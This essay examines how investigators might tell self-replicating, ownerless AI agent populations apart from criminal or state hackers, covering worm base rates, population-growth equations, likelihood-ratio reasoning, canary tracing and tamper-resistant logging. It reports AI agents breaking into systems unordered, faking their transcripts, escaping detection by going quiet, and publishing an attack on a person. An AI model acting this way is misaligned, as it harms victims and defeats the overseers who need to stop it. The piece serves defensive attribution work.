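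The history of computer worms would strengthen the suspicion if the analysts realised that the software was copying itself. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) reports that individual hackers regularly launched large worms between 1998 and 2005, but that better security has since made this much harder, and that states have carried out the recent major attacks. This is a useful base rate for worms that people wrote, but it would mislead analysts if an AI model could find its own way into each new machine, because the worm's spread would no longer show that a skilled team was behind it.

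Whether the copies are filed as crime or espionage depends on how they get their hardware. Copies that pay for servers need an income, so they look like criminals. Copies that run on stolen hardware have no bills to pay and nothing to sell, so they look like spies.

The fraud squad and the company's analysts might eventually compare their evidence and find the same model weights on the machines in both cases. This ought to make them doubt both verdicts, but they could also combine them. Some states do employ hackers who steal money as well as secrets, and such a group would explain the mining, the hired workers and the antenna company. Stronger evidence linking the two cases would make this third verdict seem more convincing, though it would also be wrong.

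Matching the weights also works only if the copies stay identical. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, showed that small language models can reproduce by copying and altering their own weights, and that selection improves them over generations. Such descendants would have different weights at every site, so a simple file comparison would not show that they were related. Hintze found that another method, in which the parent trains its offspring on the parent's output, is not yet technically or economically feasible for large models.

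### What the wrong label changes

If a gang were behind the forty accounts, arresting its members would stop the activity, or at least leave nobody to restart it. Here the police can arrest only the two hired workers, and the population could hire someone else. Prosecutors might also treat the workers as members of a gang whose leaders seem to have escaped.

Sanctions would work slightly better because a sanctions list can include cryptocurrency wallet addresses, and exchanges that obey it will refuse the coins. Copies that rent their servers would then have trouble paying for them, but copies on hijacked machines would be unaffected. Sanctions would not pressure an agent the way they pressure people, because it has no foreign home or bank account to lose.

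If a copy did demand a ransom, it could bargain as fluently as a person, but the victim would have no assurance that other copies would honor the deal. The usual reason to trust an extortionist is that a gang that breaks its word will find it harder to collect next time. That reason applies to the copies only if they share a reputation and care about it.

Seizing a server can cripple a botnet that depends on it, but against a population like Guan and colleagues' worm, it would remove one copy and cut off the weaker devices that relied on that copy until they found another infected GPU. Police also couldn't count on a self-delete command like the one that made the PlugX clean-up possible.

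The espionage label would do more damage. A government that publicly blamed the country hosting the university server would be accusing an innocent state. That state would deny the charge, as a guilty one would, and might retaliate with sanctions or a cyberattack. The mistake would also become harder to correct, because the accused state would be unlikely to hand over the university's logs, which are the best evidence that the intruder came from somewhere else.

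Espionage cases also tend to be secret. A security service that believes it has found a foreign spy may prefer to watch quietly to learn what the spy is after. This can be worthwhile with a human spy, but a self-copying agent can spread in the meantime. Zhou and Freeman expect that a population on household devices might take days to double. If it doubled every three days, one copy would become 128 in three weeks. The service might also keep the technical details secret, so other companies couldn't use them to check their own networks.

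Mistaking an ownerless population for crime does less harm than mistaking it for espionage, because fraud investigators routinely freeze wallets, close accounts and warn other companies. These steps would all hinder the population, even if the investigators were wrong about the cause of the activity.

### Whether ordinary defences would be enough

Many security professionals would reply that the label hardly matters. McKerchar, in *When the "attacker" is an AI agent*, written for the security company Sophos after the Hugging Face intrusion, argues that it matters "surprisingly little" whether an AI or a human is at the other end of the connection. The agents' techniques were the same as human intruders'. McKerchar recommends blocking general exploitation techniques, protecting credentials and exposing fewer systems to the internet. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker"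 Is Your Own AI Model* gives similar advice, including using passwords and keys that expire quickly and tightly isolating any system that runs AI-written code.

For a single company, this reply is largely right. The antenna maker has to close the flaw, change its passwords and rebuild its servers whether the intruder is a spy or software, and it would be foolish to wait to find out which. The advice also holds up fairly well against a worm that can adapt. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that a worm like Guan and colleagues' might keep running after its launcher or first server was gone. But dividing the network into segments, cancelling stolen credentials, isolating infected machines and patching flaws would still block its routes.

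The Hugging Face case is weaker support for the reply than it seems. Hugging Face locked the agents out, but OpenAI then found them and switched them off, so nobody learned whether the same defences would have held for months against copies that had survived elsewhere and kept trying. McKerchar also points out that the attack was noisy and that existing detections caught it, and regards an AI's ability to stay quiet as the more important question.

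The agents could also spread before a company detects them. Air and colleagues' agents took 30 to 60 minutes for each replication, and the paper cites a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intrusion. In that time, a single copy could make at least 240 consecutive attempts to spread. Moving the weights should make the intrusion easier to detect, since Qwen3.5-122B takes up about 119 gigabytes, and experts told Live Science they expected transfers that large to stand out on a monitored network. They would stand out less at a company that works with AI, where staff often move such files. A model with 9 billion parameters would also need only about 18 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter.

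Once copies can re-establish themselves, it is no longer enough to ask whether a defence works on one network. What matters is whether defenders everywhere, taken together, remove copies faster than the remaining ones replace them. Crawley and Tanaka express this in a simple equation for a population of N agents that work together:

τ dN/dt = N[κp(N) − μ]

Here τ is the time one attempt to add agents takes, and p(N) is the chance that it succeeds. A successful attempt adds κ new agents for each existing one. In the same time, the population loses a fraction μ of its agents, for example because defenders find them. The population grows if κp(N) is larger than μ and shrinks if it is smaller.

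Because agents can share discoveries and divide up work, p(N) may rise with the size of the population. The population can then have a critical size below which it dies out and above which it grows, even if no single agent becomes more capable. Suppose, for illustration, that κ is 0.5 and defenders remove 10% of the agents in each period, so an attempt needs a 20% chance of success for the population to hold steady. If 1,000 agents succeed 30% of the time, the population grows by 5% per period. If 100 agents succeed only 15% of the time, it shrinks by 2.5%. A clean-up that removed 900 of the 1,000 agents would therefore leave a population that kept shrinking, but one that removed 300 might have no lasting effect.

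This is more encouraging than the idea that defenders have to find every copy, and it supports the reply. Patching lowers p, short-lived credentials lower both p and κ, and better detection raises μ, whatever the investigators believe about the cause. The model is deliberately simple, and Crawley and Tanaka don't offer it as a forecast. It assumes that the share of agents lost stays the same as the population grows, although a large population would probably be easier to notice, and that the agents don't run out of machines to take over. Putting the laboratory success rates into the equation wouldn't show whether a real population would grow, because those rates come from easy targets and, in Palisade's case, from agents that knew where to attack.

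But the label affects how many organisations take part in the clean-up and for how long. If the antenna company's case is secret, the next victim won't know what to look for, and μ stays low there. The label also affects when investigators stop. A gang that has lost its money and its helpers is usually no longer a threat, so the fraud squad would have good reason to close its file once it had arrested the two workers, frozen the wallet and shut the forty accounts, even though the copies on the antenna company's servers would still be running.

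## What evidence would overturn the presumption

Nearly all the observations in the fraud squad's file fitted a gang and an ownerless population equally well, so they didn't help the squad choose between the two. Investigators need observations that are much more probable under one explanation than under another, and the likelihood ratio measures how much more. If wallets stayed untouched for a year in 60% of ownerless cases and 2% of thefts, an untouched wallet would have a ratio of 30 in favour of an ownerless population. Investigators multiply their initial odds by this ratio to get their new odds.

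Forensic scientists have proposed the same method for a related problem, the Trojan horse defence, in which a suspect blames malicious software for what investigators found on the computer. *Evaluating digital forensic findings in Trojan horse defense cases using Bayesian networks* weighs such claims with likelihood ratios and combines the findings using a diagram of how they relate to one another. *Formulating propositions in Trojan horse defense cases* (2025) sorts the ways illegal material can reach a device into five categories, including accidents by the suspect and acts by other people.

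When there are more than two explanations, each pair has its own ratio. In the invented figures for the forty accounts, three weeks of silence favoured an ownerless population over a directing criminal by 45 to 1, but over software that someone had launched and left by only 1.8 to 1.

### A search that finds nobody

The figure of 45 depended on a guess that a directing criminal has a 2% chance of staying out of sight for three weeks. If careful criminals manage it 40% of the time, the ratio drops to 2.25. In general, if investigators miss a certain share of the operators who exist, a failed search can favour the absence of an operator by a ratio of at most 1 divided by that share. The limit is 100 for investigators who miss 1% of operators, but 1.25, which is very weak evidence, for those who miss 80%.

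Repeating the same search adds little evidence, because an operator who avoided the first search will probably avoid the second for the same reason. It would be more useful to know how often the search succeeds. A security company could measure this by having an employee run an agent against a test network several times and counting how often its analysts trace the agent to that employee. Without that figure, investigators who find no operator should be barely less confident that one exists.

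### Six kinds of evidence

Nobody has a confirmed ownerless population to measure against, so the grades in this table are judgements.

| Evidence | Strength | What it separates | Who holds the record | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A developer matches the activity to its own logs | Very strong | An unknowing owner from the rest | The developer | A developer may overlook a match or keep quiet about it. |
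| Recovered instructions contain nothing from a person for months | Strong | Directed activity from the rest | Whoever has the machine | An operator may have deleted messages. |
| Billing or model-provider records lead to a paying customer | Strong | Activity with an owner from an ownerless population | The model provider or hosting company | The customer may be another victim. |
| Activity is unchanged after an arrest, a seized server or a frozen account | Moderate | Directed activity from the rest | Police and whoever watches the traffic | Police may have the wrong person. |
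| All income goes on computing power | Moderate, and stronger over time | A profit-seeking operator from an ownerless population | Exchanges and hosting companies | A gang may be reinvesting. |
| Working hours and pace | Weak | Software from a person at a keyboard | The victim | Anyone can program a schedule or a delay. |

A match in a developer's logs would come closest to ending the case of the forty accounts, because investigators would then know of someone who can switch the agents off. The lack of a match is far weaker evidence. Slashdot's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Tried to Breach Government Site in May* (2026) relays a New York Times report of at least four more incidents in which OpenAI's agents hacked or tried to break into government and university websites without being instructed to. The May attempt became public only in September, so developers asked about it in June might have sincerely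 denied it.

Model providers' records are hard to use because the provider has logs of what the agent read and wrote, the victim has logs of what it did, and neither can easily find the other's. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, propose to link the two sets of logs with a canary, a distinctive piece of text that investigators leave where the agent will read it, such as a made-up reference code (RMA-7T4Q19) in a support message. The investigators then ask providers to search a short period of their logs for the code, and a match identifies a customer's account.

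An operator who expects this can have a program reword everything before it reaches the model. To counter that, Chocron and colleagues put the signal in something the agent needs for its task, such as the mix of topic and tone in a phone call, so that removing it makes the agent worse at its job. In their tests, simple codes worked almost perfectly when the operator was not trying to hide, and the subtler signals still worked after rewording.

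The team could plant a canary, a unique code, among the passwords that the software on the forty accounts searches for, and model providers could then check whether the code appears in any customer's traffic. If it led to a customer who had paid for the model for months, that would be strong evidence of an owner. If it led to a dentist whose access key had been stolen, it would only identify another victim, although the provider could then cancel the key. If no provider found the code, the software might be running on its own copy of a model's weights, which this method doesn't cover and which an agent could do whether a thief controlled it or no one did.

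### Instructions, interruptions and income

Investigators who get hold of a machine can look for the source of the agent's instructions. In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) found where OpenClaw leaves traces by installing it on a virtual computer and comparing copies of the disk from before and after each step. An investigator can often trace an action back to a user's message, a stored memory, a scheduled task or the agent's own earlier reasoning. Gruber and Hilgert sort actions into those a user ordered, those the agent derived from an ambiguous order, those it started itself, and those investigators can't classify.

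When an OpenClaw agent hands work to a second agent, the second agent's transcript can label the assignment as a message from a "user", so an investigator who reads only that transcript could mistake the first agent for a person. A Telegram message is better evidence of a human operator, because the log can include the sender's name and account number.

The best evidence that the forty accounts were run by copies of software with no owner would be a chain of transcripts in which every order for six months came from another copy. This would make it very unlikely that anyone was directing the software, though someone could still have launched it and be able to stop it.

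An arrest or a server seizure can test the presumption, provided that it affects the right person. If the activity continues, the arrested person was probably not directing it alone. If it stops, the police may have caught the operator, but *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) warns that a rogue AI would probably stay quiet if responders had contained it but not removed it. The silence could tempt responders to switch infected systems back on too early.

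An interruption that only a person can repair can help show which agents have attentive owners. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, went offline for 44 hours in early 2026 after a security breach, and someone then had to log every agent back in. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) measured how evenly each account spaced its posts. Most of the agents ran on OpenClaw, which wakes them on a schedule, so the paper treats uneven gaps as a sign that a person was prompting the agent. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the outage, 87.7% had uneven gaps, compared with 36.9% overall. The agents whose owners were paying attention seem to have come back first.

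The cloud provider could try something similar by locking ten of the forty accounts until someone passes an identity check by phone. A caller with a convincing story would suggest a thief, though an agent might have hired the caller. If nobody called, the team would learn little, because a thief with thirty accounts left might not risk calling.

How long an operation's income goes uncollected matters more than the amount. Many gangs would spend their first month's earnings on more servers, but a thief who had taken nothing after two years would have to be very patient, dead or in prison. Investigators should also check who owns the hosting company, since a thief who secretly controls it could collect the profit as server rent. A spy agency doesn't need the money, so uncollected income can't rule one out.

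Working hours and pace are easy to observe but are little evidence of whether a human was directing the activity. In a follow-up on The Shamblog, Shambaugh reported that the agent MJ Rathbun had been active day and night for 59 hours and published its attack on him eight hours in. This is good evidence that software was doing the work, but its operator could still have sent an instruction at any point during those hours.

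### How practitioners rated twelve traces

Bollinger and colleagues also rated timing low. Their study, from Arcadia Impact, combined a literature review with 14 interviews with practitioners in fields such as cybersecurity, human rights investigation and AI safety. They rated 12 traces by how feasible they are to observe and how valuable they are for detection.

| Trace | Feasibility | Value |
|---|---|---|
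| Users' transcripts of AI systems manipulating people or ignoring instructions | High | High |
| Doing far more than the task needs, or using great skill on a trivial target | High | High |
| Network traffic to companies that run large models | Medium | High |
| Plausible explanations that hide what the system is doing | Medium | High |
| Unexpected outside connections or copies | Low, but high with a regulator's access | High |
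| Budgets, purchases and filings that show an institution drifting | High | Medium |
| Public code repositories, including leaked keys | High | Medium |
| Reports in AI incident databases | High | Medium |
| Suppliers' security records | Medium | Medium |
| Habits in how agents set up servers, such as preferred domain names | Medium | Medium |
| Odd decisions, such as replaying patterns from training data | Medium | Medium |
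| Nonstop activity or inhumanly fast posting | Medium | Low |

The verdicts on timing and output come mainly from three of the interviewees, who gave three reasons to distrust timing. Attackers have randomised their timing for years to avoid detection. A rogue AI could operate only during office hours. An agent with no deadline might also look human without trying to, because it divides its work into ordinary steps.

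All three interviewees thought the amount of output was the most reliable sign of an AI operator. One explained that human attackers have limited time and energy, so they do the minimum. A person might disguise one function in a program and rename a few variables, whereas an AI system might disguise the entire program. The interviewees also found it suspicious if an attacker used the skills of a state agency on a target with hardly any defences.

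These ratings help recognise an AI agent, but they aren't likelihood ratios for whether it has an operator. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did far more than they needed to, and they belonged to OpenAI. A criminal's agent would probably be just as thorough, so thoroughness has a likelihood ratio close to 1 between a directed agent and an ownerless one. One interviewee called monitoring traffic to model providers the most reliable detection strategy available, but every agent that rents its model produces such traffic, so its ratio is also close to 1.

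Another interviewee expected a rogue agent to repair the flaw it had used to break in, so that nobody could follow it. Bollinger and colleagues consider this unlike anything human attackers do, but criminals who hijack servers to mine cryptocurrency have long done the same to keep rivals out.

Better figures would require data that hardly anyone collects. One interviewee pointed out that teams defending company networks don't record whether an attack involved AI, because knowing this doesn't change how they stop it. If they recorded both this and whether anyone later found an operator, analysts could start to estimate the ratios.

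### Four clues, worked through

The following figures are invented. Suppose the team starts with odds of 1 to 10,000 that the software on the forty accounts is ownerless and not operated. "Operated" means that someone is directing the software or could still stop it. The team then finds four clues.

- All income has gone on servers for a year, with a ratio of 5.
- Nothing changed after police arrested the main suspect, with a ratio of 10.
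- Nothing changed after an exchange froze one of the wallets, with a ratio of 8.
- Six months of recovered instructions contain nothing from a person, with a ratio of 10.

If the clues are independent, the team can multiply the ratios, which gives 4,000. The odds become 4,000 to 10,000, or 0.4, and the probability of an ownerless population is 0.4 divided by 1.4, or about 29%. The team would still think an operator more likely, but ending the investigation would be reckless.

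But the second and third clues may not be independent, because an operator who had stopped paying attention would ignore both the arrest and the frozen wallet. If the ratio of 8 only repeats what the team learned from the arrest, the remaining ratios multiply to 500, the odds are 0.05, and the probability is about 5%, so wrongly assuming independence would raise the result almost sixfold.

The starting odds matter even more. If the team had started at 1 to 100, all four clues together would have raised the odds to 40 to 1, or a probability of about 98%. Two investigators who agree on every clue could still reach very different conclusions if they started from different odds.

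### Choosing the starting odds

Counting solved cases can't justify odds as low as 1 to 10,000 that an attack is ownerless. Ruling out a share above 1 in 10,000 at 95% confidence would take about 30,000 solved cases, none of them ownerless, and investigators have published far fewer cases of AI-run attacks than that. Odds that low have to be based mainly on what agents can do and on the long record of human crime.

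The starting odds also depend on which cases the team compares its own with. Among all stolen cloud accounts, odds of 1 to 10,000 for the ownerless explanation are probably too high, since ordinary thieves steal so many. Among incidents in which an AI agent has installed its own weights on one machine after another, 1 to 100 might be reasonable. But a team that uses the copying to justify the higher starting odds can't also count it as evidence later. The odds should also rise as small models get better at copying themselves, so an estimate from 2025 would already be out of date.

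The incidents of 2026 mostly suggest that an AI agent with no apparent operator has an owner who is unaware of what it is doing. Furze reviewed that summer's cases, including one in which a government lost 2,500 personnel records to a swarm of open-source agents, and concluded that none involved a rogue AI. But several of the agents belonged to organisations that did not know what the agents were doing. Investigators who find an agent and no operator should therefore start by treating an unaware owner as much more likely than a population of agents without owners.

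Investigators could write down their starting odds before they see the evidence and give a range if they disagree. Even a result as low as 5% would justify asking the large developers to search their logs, because the request takes little effort and could also reveal an owner who didn't know about the activity.

### "The AI did it"

A person responsible for an attack may want investigators to believe that nobody is. Courts have already heard an older version of this claim. In Britain, a self-admitted hacker named Caffrey was tried and acquitted over an attack on the Port of Houston. According to Purdue University's *The Trojan Horse Defense in Cybercrime Cases*, the defence argued that other hackers had framed him with malware, and that the police had found no trace of it because it had wiped its traces.

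*Digital Forensics Institute in Malaysia* (2012) states that prosecutors must refute such claims with certainty, or the court must find the accused innocent. This gives defendants a reason to make false claims, and the 2026 incidents, in which agents broke into systems without orders, make those claims more believable. Investigators can still test them. Ali (2025), in *R v F (2025)*, describes working with a police investigator to examine a defendant's claim that a hacker was to blame.

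An operator's claim not to have directed an agent has a likelihood ratio close to 1, because guilty and innocent operators would both make it. People rarely weigh such a claim with numbers, but Shambaugh did in the MJ Rathbun case. In a later post on The Shamblog, he gave 75% odds that the agent had written its attack on him without the operator ordering or approving it, 20% that the operator had directed it, and 5% that a person had written it while pretending to be an AI.

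Some of Shambaugh's evidence for the first explanation didn't depend on trusting the operator. The agent had done research and published long posts too quickly for a person. Its posts used straight apostrophes, whereas the operator's statement used curly ones, as a word processor would. Against that explanation, the operator was anonymous, had waited six days, and could have invented the file of personality instructions that seemed to explain the agent's behaviour. Shambaugh's percentages are one person's judgement, and he was the victim. But he listed the evidence for each explanation, so readers can disagree with a particular step.

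Shambaugh had also proposed a simple test of ownership, asking anyone who said the agent was theirs to send him a unique key and then post it from one of the agent's accounts. This would prove control of the account, although someone who had hijacked it could also pass.

Humans have posed as agents. Li cites an investigation that found anyone could post as any agent on Moltbook, and security researchers who traced the platform's claimed 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 human accounts. Li examined six viral topics there and found no clear case of an autonomous agent starting one.

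An intelligence service might be better at this than a lone criminal. It could leave the coins alone, remove its command channel and let investigators discover the copying, but it would still want the stolen information. The antenna company could therefore plant a false design and watch for someone to use it. If the same error turned up in a foreign product, that would be strong evidence of a beneficiary and probably of an operator. The company would learn little if the error never turned up.

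Companies have a similar motive to exaggerate how independent their agents are. Higgins (2026), in *There are no “rogue” AI agents*, argues that the word "rogue" lets companies such as OpenAI escape blame, and that AI can't act independently at all. The claim that AI can't act independently is hard to reconcile with the July intrusion, in which no person ordered the steps. The point about blame doesn't depend on that claim, because OpenAI was responsible for containing its agents whether or not it told them what to do.

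### Records that the agents wrote

A long record without human instructions is the clue that most affects whether activity is judged to be directed, but an agent could forge it. *HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem as a record "produced by the suspects". OpenAI's agents had already faked entries in their transcripts in July. *HANSARD* would treat an agent's account of its reasoning as something for investigators to explain, not as testimony.

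One proposal is to record agents from outside at points they can't avoid, such as when they call the model, use a tool or send a message. Ordinary tamper-proof logging can prove that nobody changed an entry, but not that the log is complete. The proposed system therefore numbers the entries in each channel, so that a missing one leaves a gap. It also requires matching evidence from more than one party before a report names the person or organisation that the agents worked for.

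The design includes a measure for harm that many interchangeable agents cause together:

ρ = [v(A) − Σ v(a)] / v(A)

Here v(A) is how much harm investigators would have prevented by removing all the agents, and v(a) is how much they would have prevented by removing only agent a. Suppose any of three copies of an agent could have stolen the passwords alone. Removing one copy changes nothing, so each v(a) is 0, while removing all three prevents the theft, so v(A) is 1. The result is 1, which means that no single copy was necessary for the theft. An investigator with this result could stop looking for a ringleader among the copies, though a person might still be directing all three.

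An organisation has to install the *HANSARD* design before anything goes wrong, and agents on stolen machines wouldn't have it. Investigators can apply part of the idea by relying on records that the agents can't reach, such as the cloud provider's network logs or the exchange's payment history. They can also compare sources on the machine itself. Gruber and Hilgert note that a command missing from OpenClaw's transcript but present in its running log suggests that the transcript was altered. Either the agent or a person covering up their orders could have altered it, so the discrepancy weakens the transcript as evidence without favouring either explanation.

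### Who could stop it

Activity that someone launched and then left alone is the hardest case, because it can look identical to an ownerless population. In both, nobody sends orders or reacts to an arrest, and the money may never reach anyone. Such activity is also hard to separate from directed activity. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) describes a range from a person who approves an agent's code before using it to one who authorises the agent to run continuously without asking.

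This creates a problem for the calculation with four clues, which grouped directed and launched activity together as "operated". Suppose 95% of operated cases are directed and 5% are launched and left, and that activity continues unchanged after an arrest in 2% of directed cases, 60% of launched ones and 90% of ownerless ones. The first such clue has a ratio of about 18 against operated cases as a whole, but it counts so heavily against direction that launched activity then makes up 61% of the remaining operated cases. A second clue with the same percentages has a ratio of only 2.4 and a third about 1.5, so further evidence that nobody is giving orders soon adds little.

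Investigators need to learn whether anyone can still stop the software. They could look in its code for a self-delete command, a key that authorises orders, or an address it checks before continuing. An address that stopped working long ago would be evidence that the person who launched the software can no longer intervene, though defenders might be able to take the address over. If that person is in custody, they might also agree to try stopping the software in front of witnesses.

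Some definitions already put control first. Bollinger and colleagues quote the International AI Safety Report, which defines loss of control as systems that "operate outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". Asking "can anyone stop it?" instead of "who started it?" is practical because investigators can ask the launcher, the developer, the model provider and the hosting company in turn, and each can answer by stopping a particular copy at an agreed time.

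It is easier to show that someone can stop an attack than to show that nobody can. Someone shut down most of Mozi about two years after its creators were arrested, and until then investigators could reasonably have believed that nobody could. A person who could stop an attack may also deny it to avoid blame, and a hosting company may be able to stop one copy but not the rest. The team should therefore record who tried, which copies stopped and on what date, and treat its answer as provisional.

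Lawyers would object that courts still need a responsible person. A victim who wants compensation has to sue someone, even if nobody can stop the software. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* supports this by attributing such agents' actions to whoever first deployed them. If investigators asked only who could stop an attack, a company might escape blame by losing control of its agents completely.

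The objection is a good reason to keep both questions. Sardianos and colleagues separate what caused an incident from who is answerable for it, and report each with its own standard of evidence. The old worms show why one name can't always serve both purposes. A prosecutor needed to find Morris, who had released his worm but couldn't stop it. The owner of a computer infected with PlugX needed help from Sekoia, which had played no part in creating that worm but could send it a command to delete itself.
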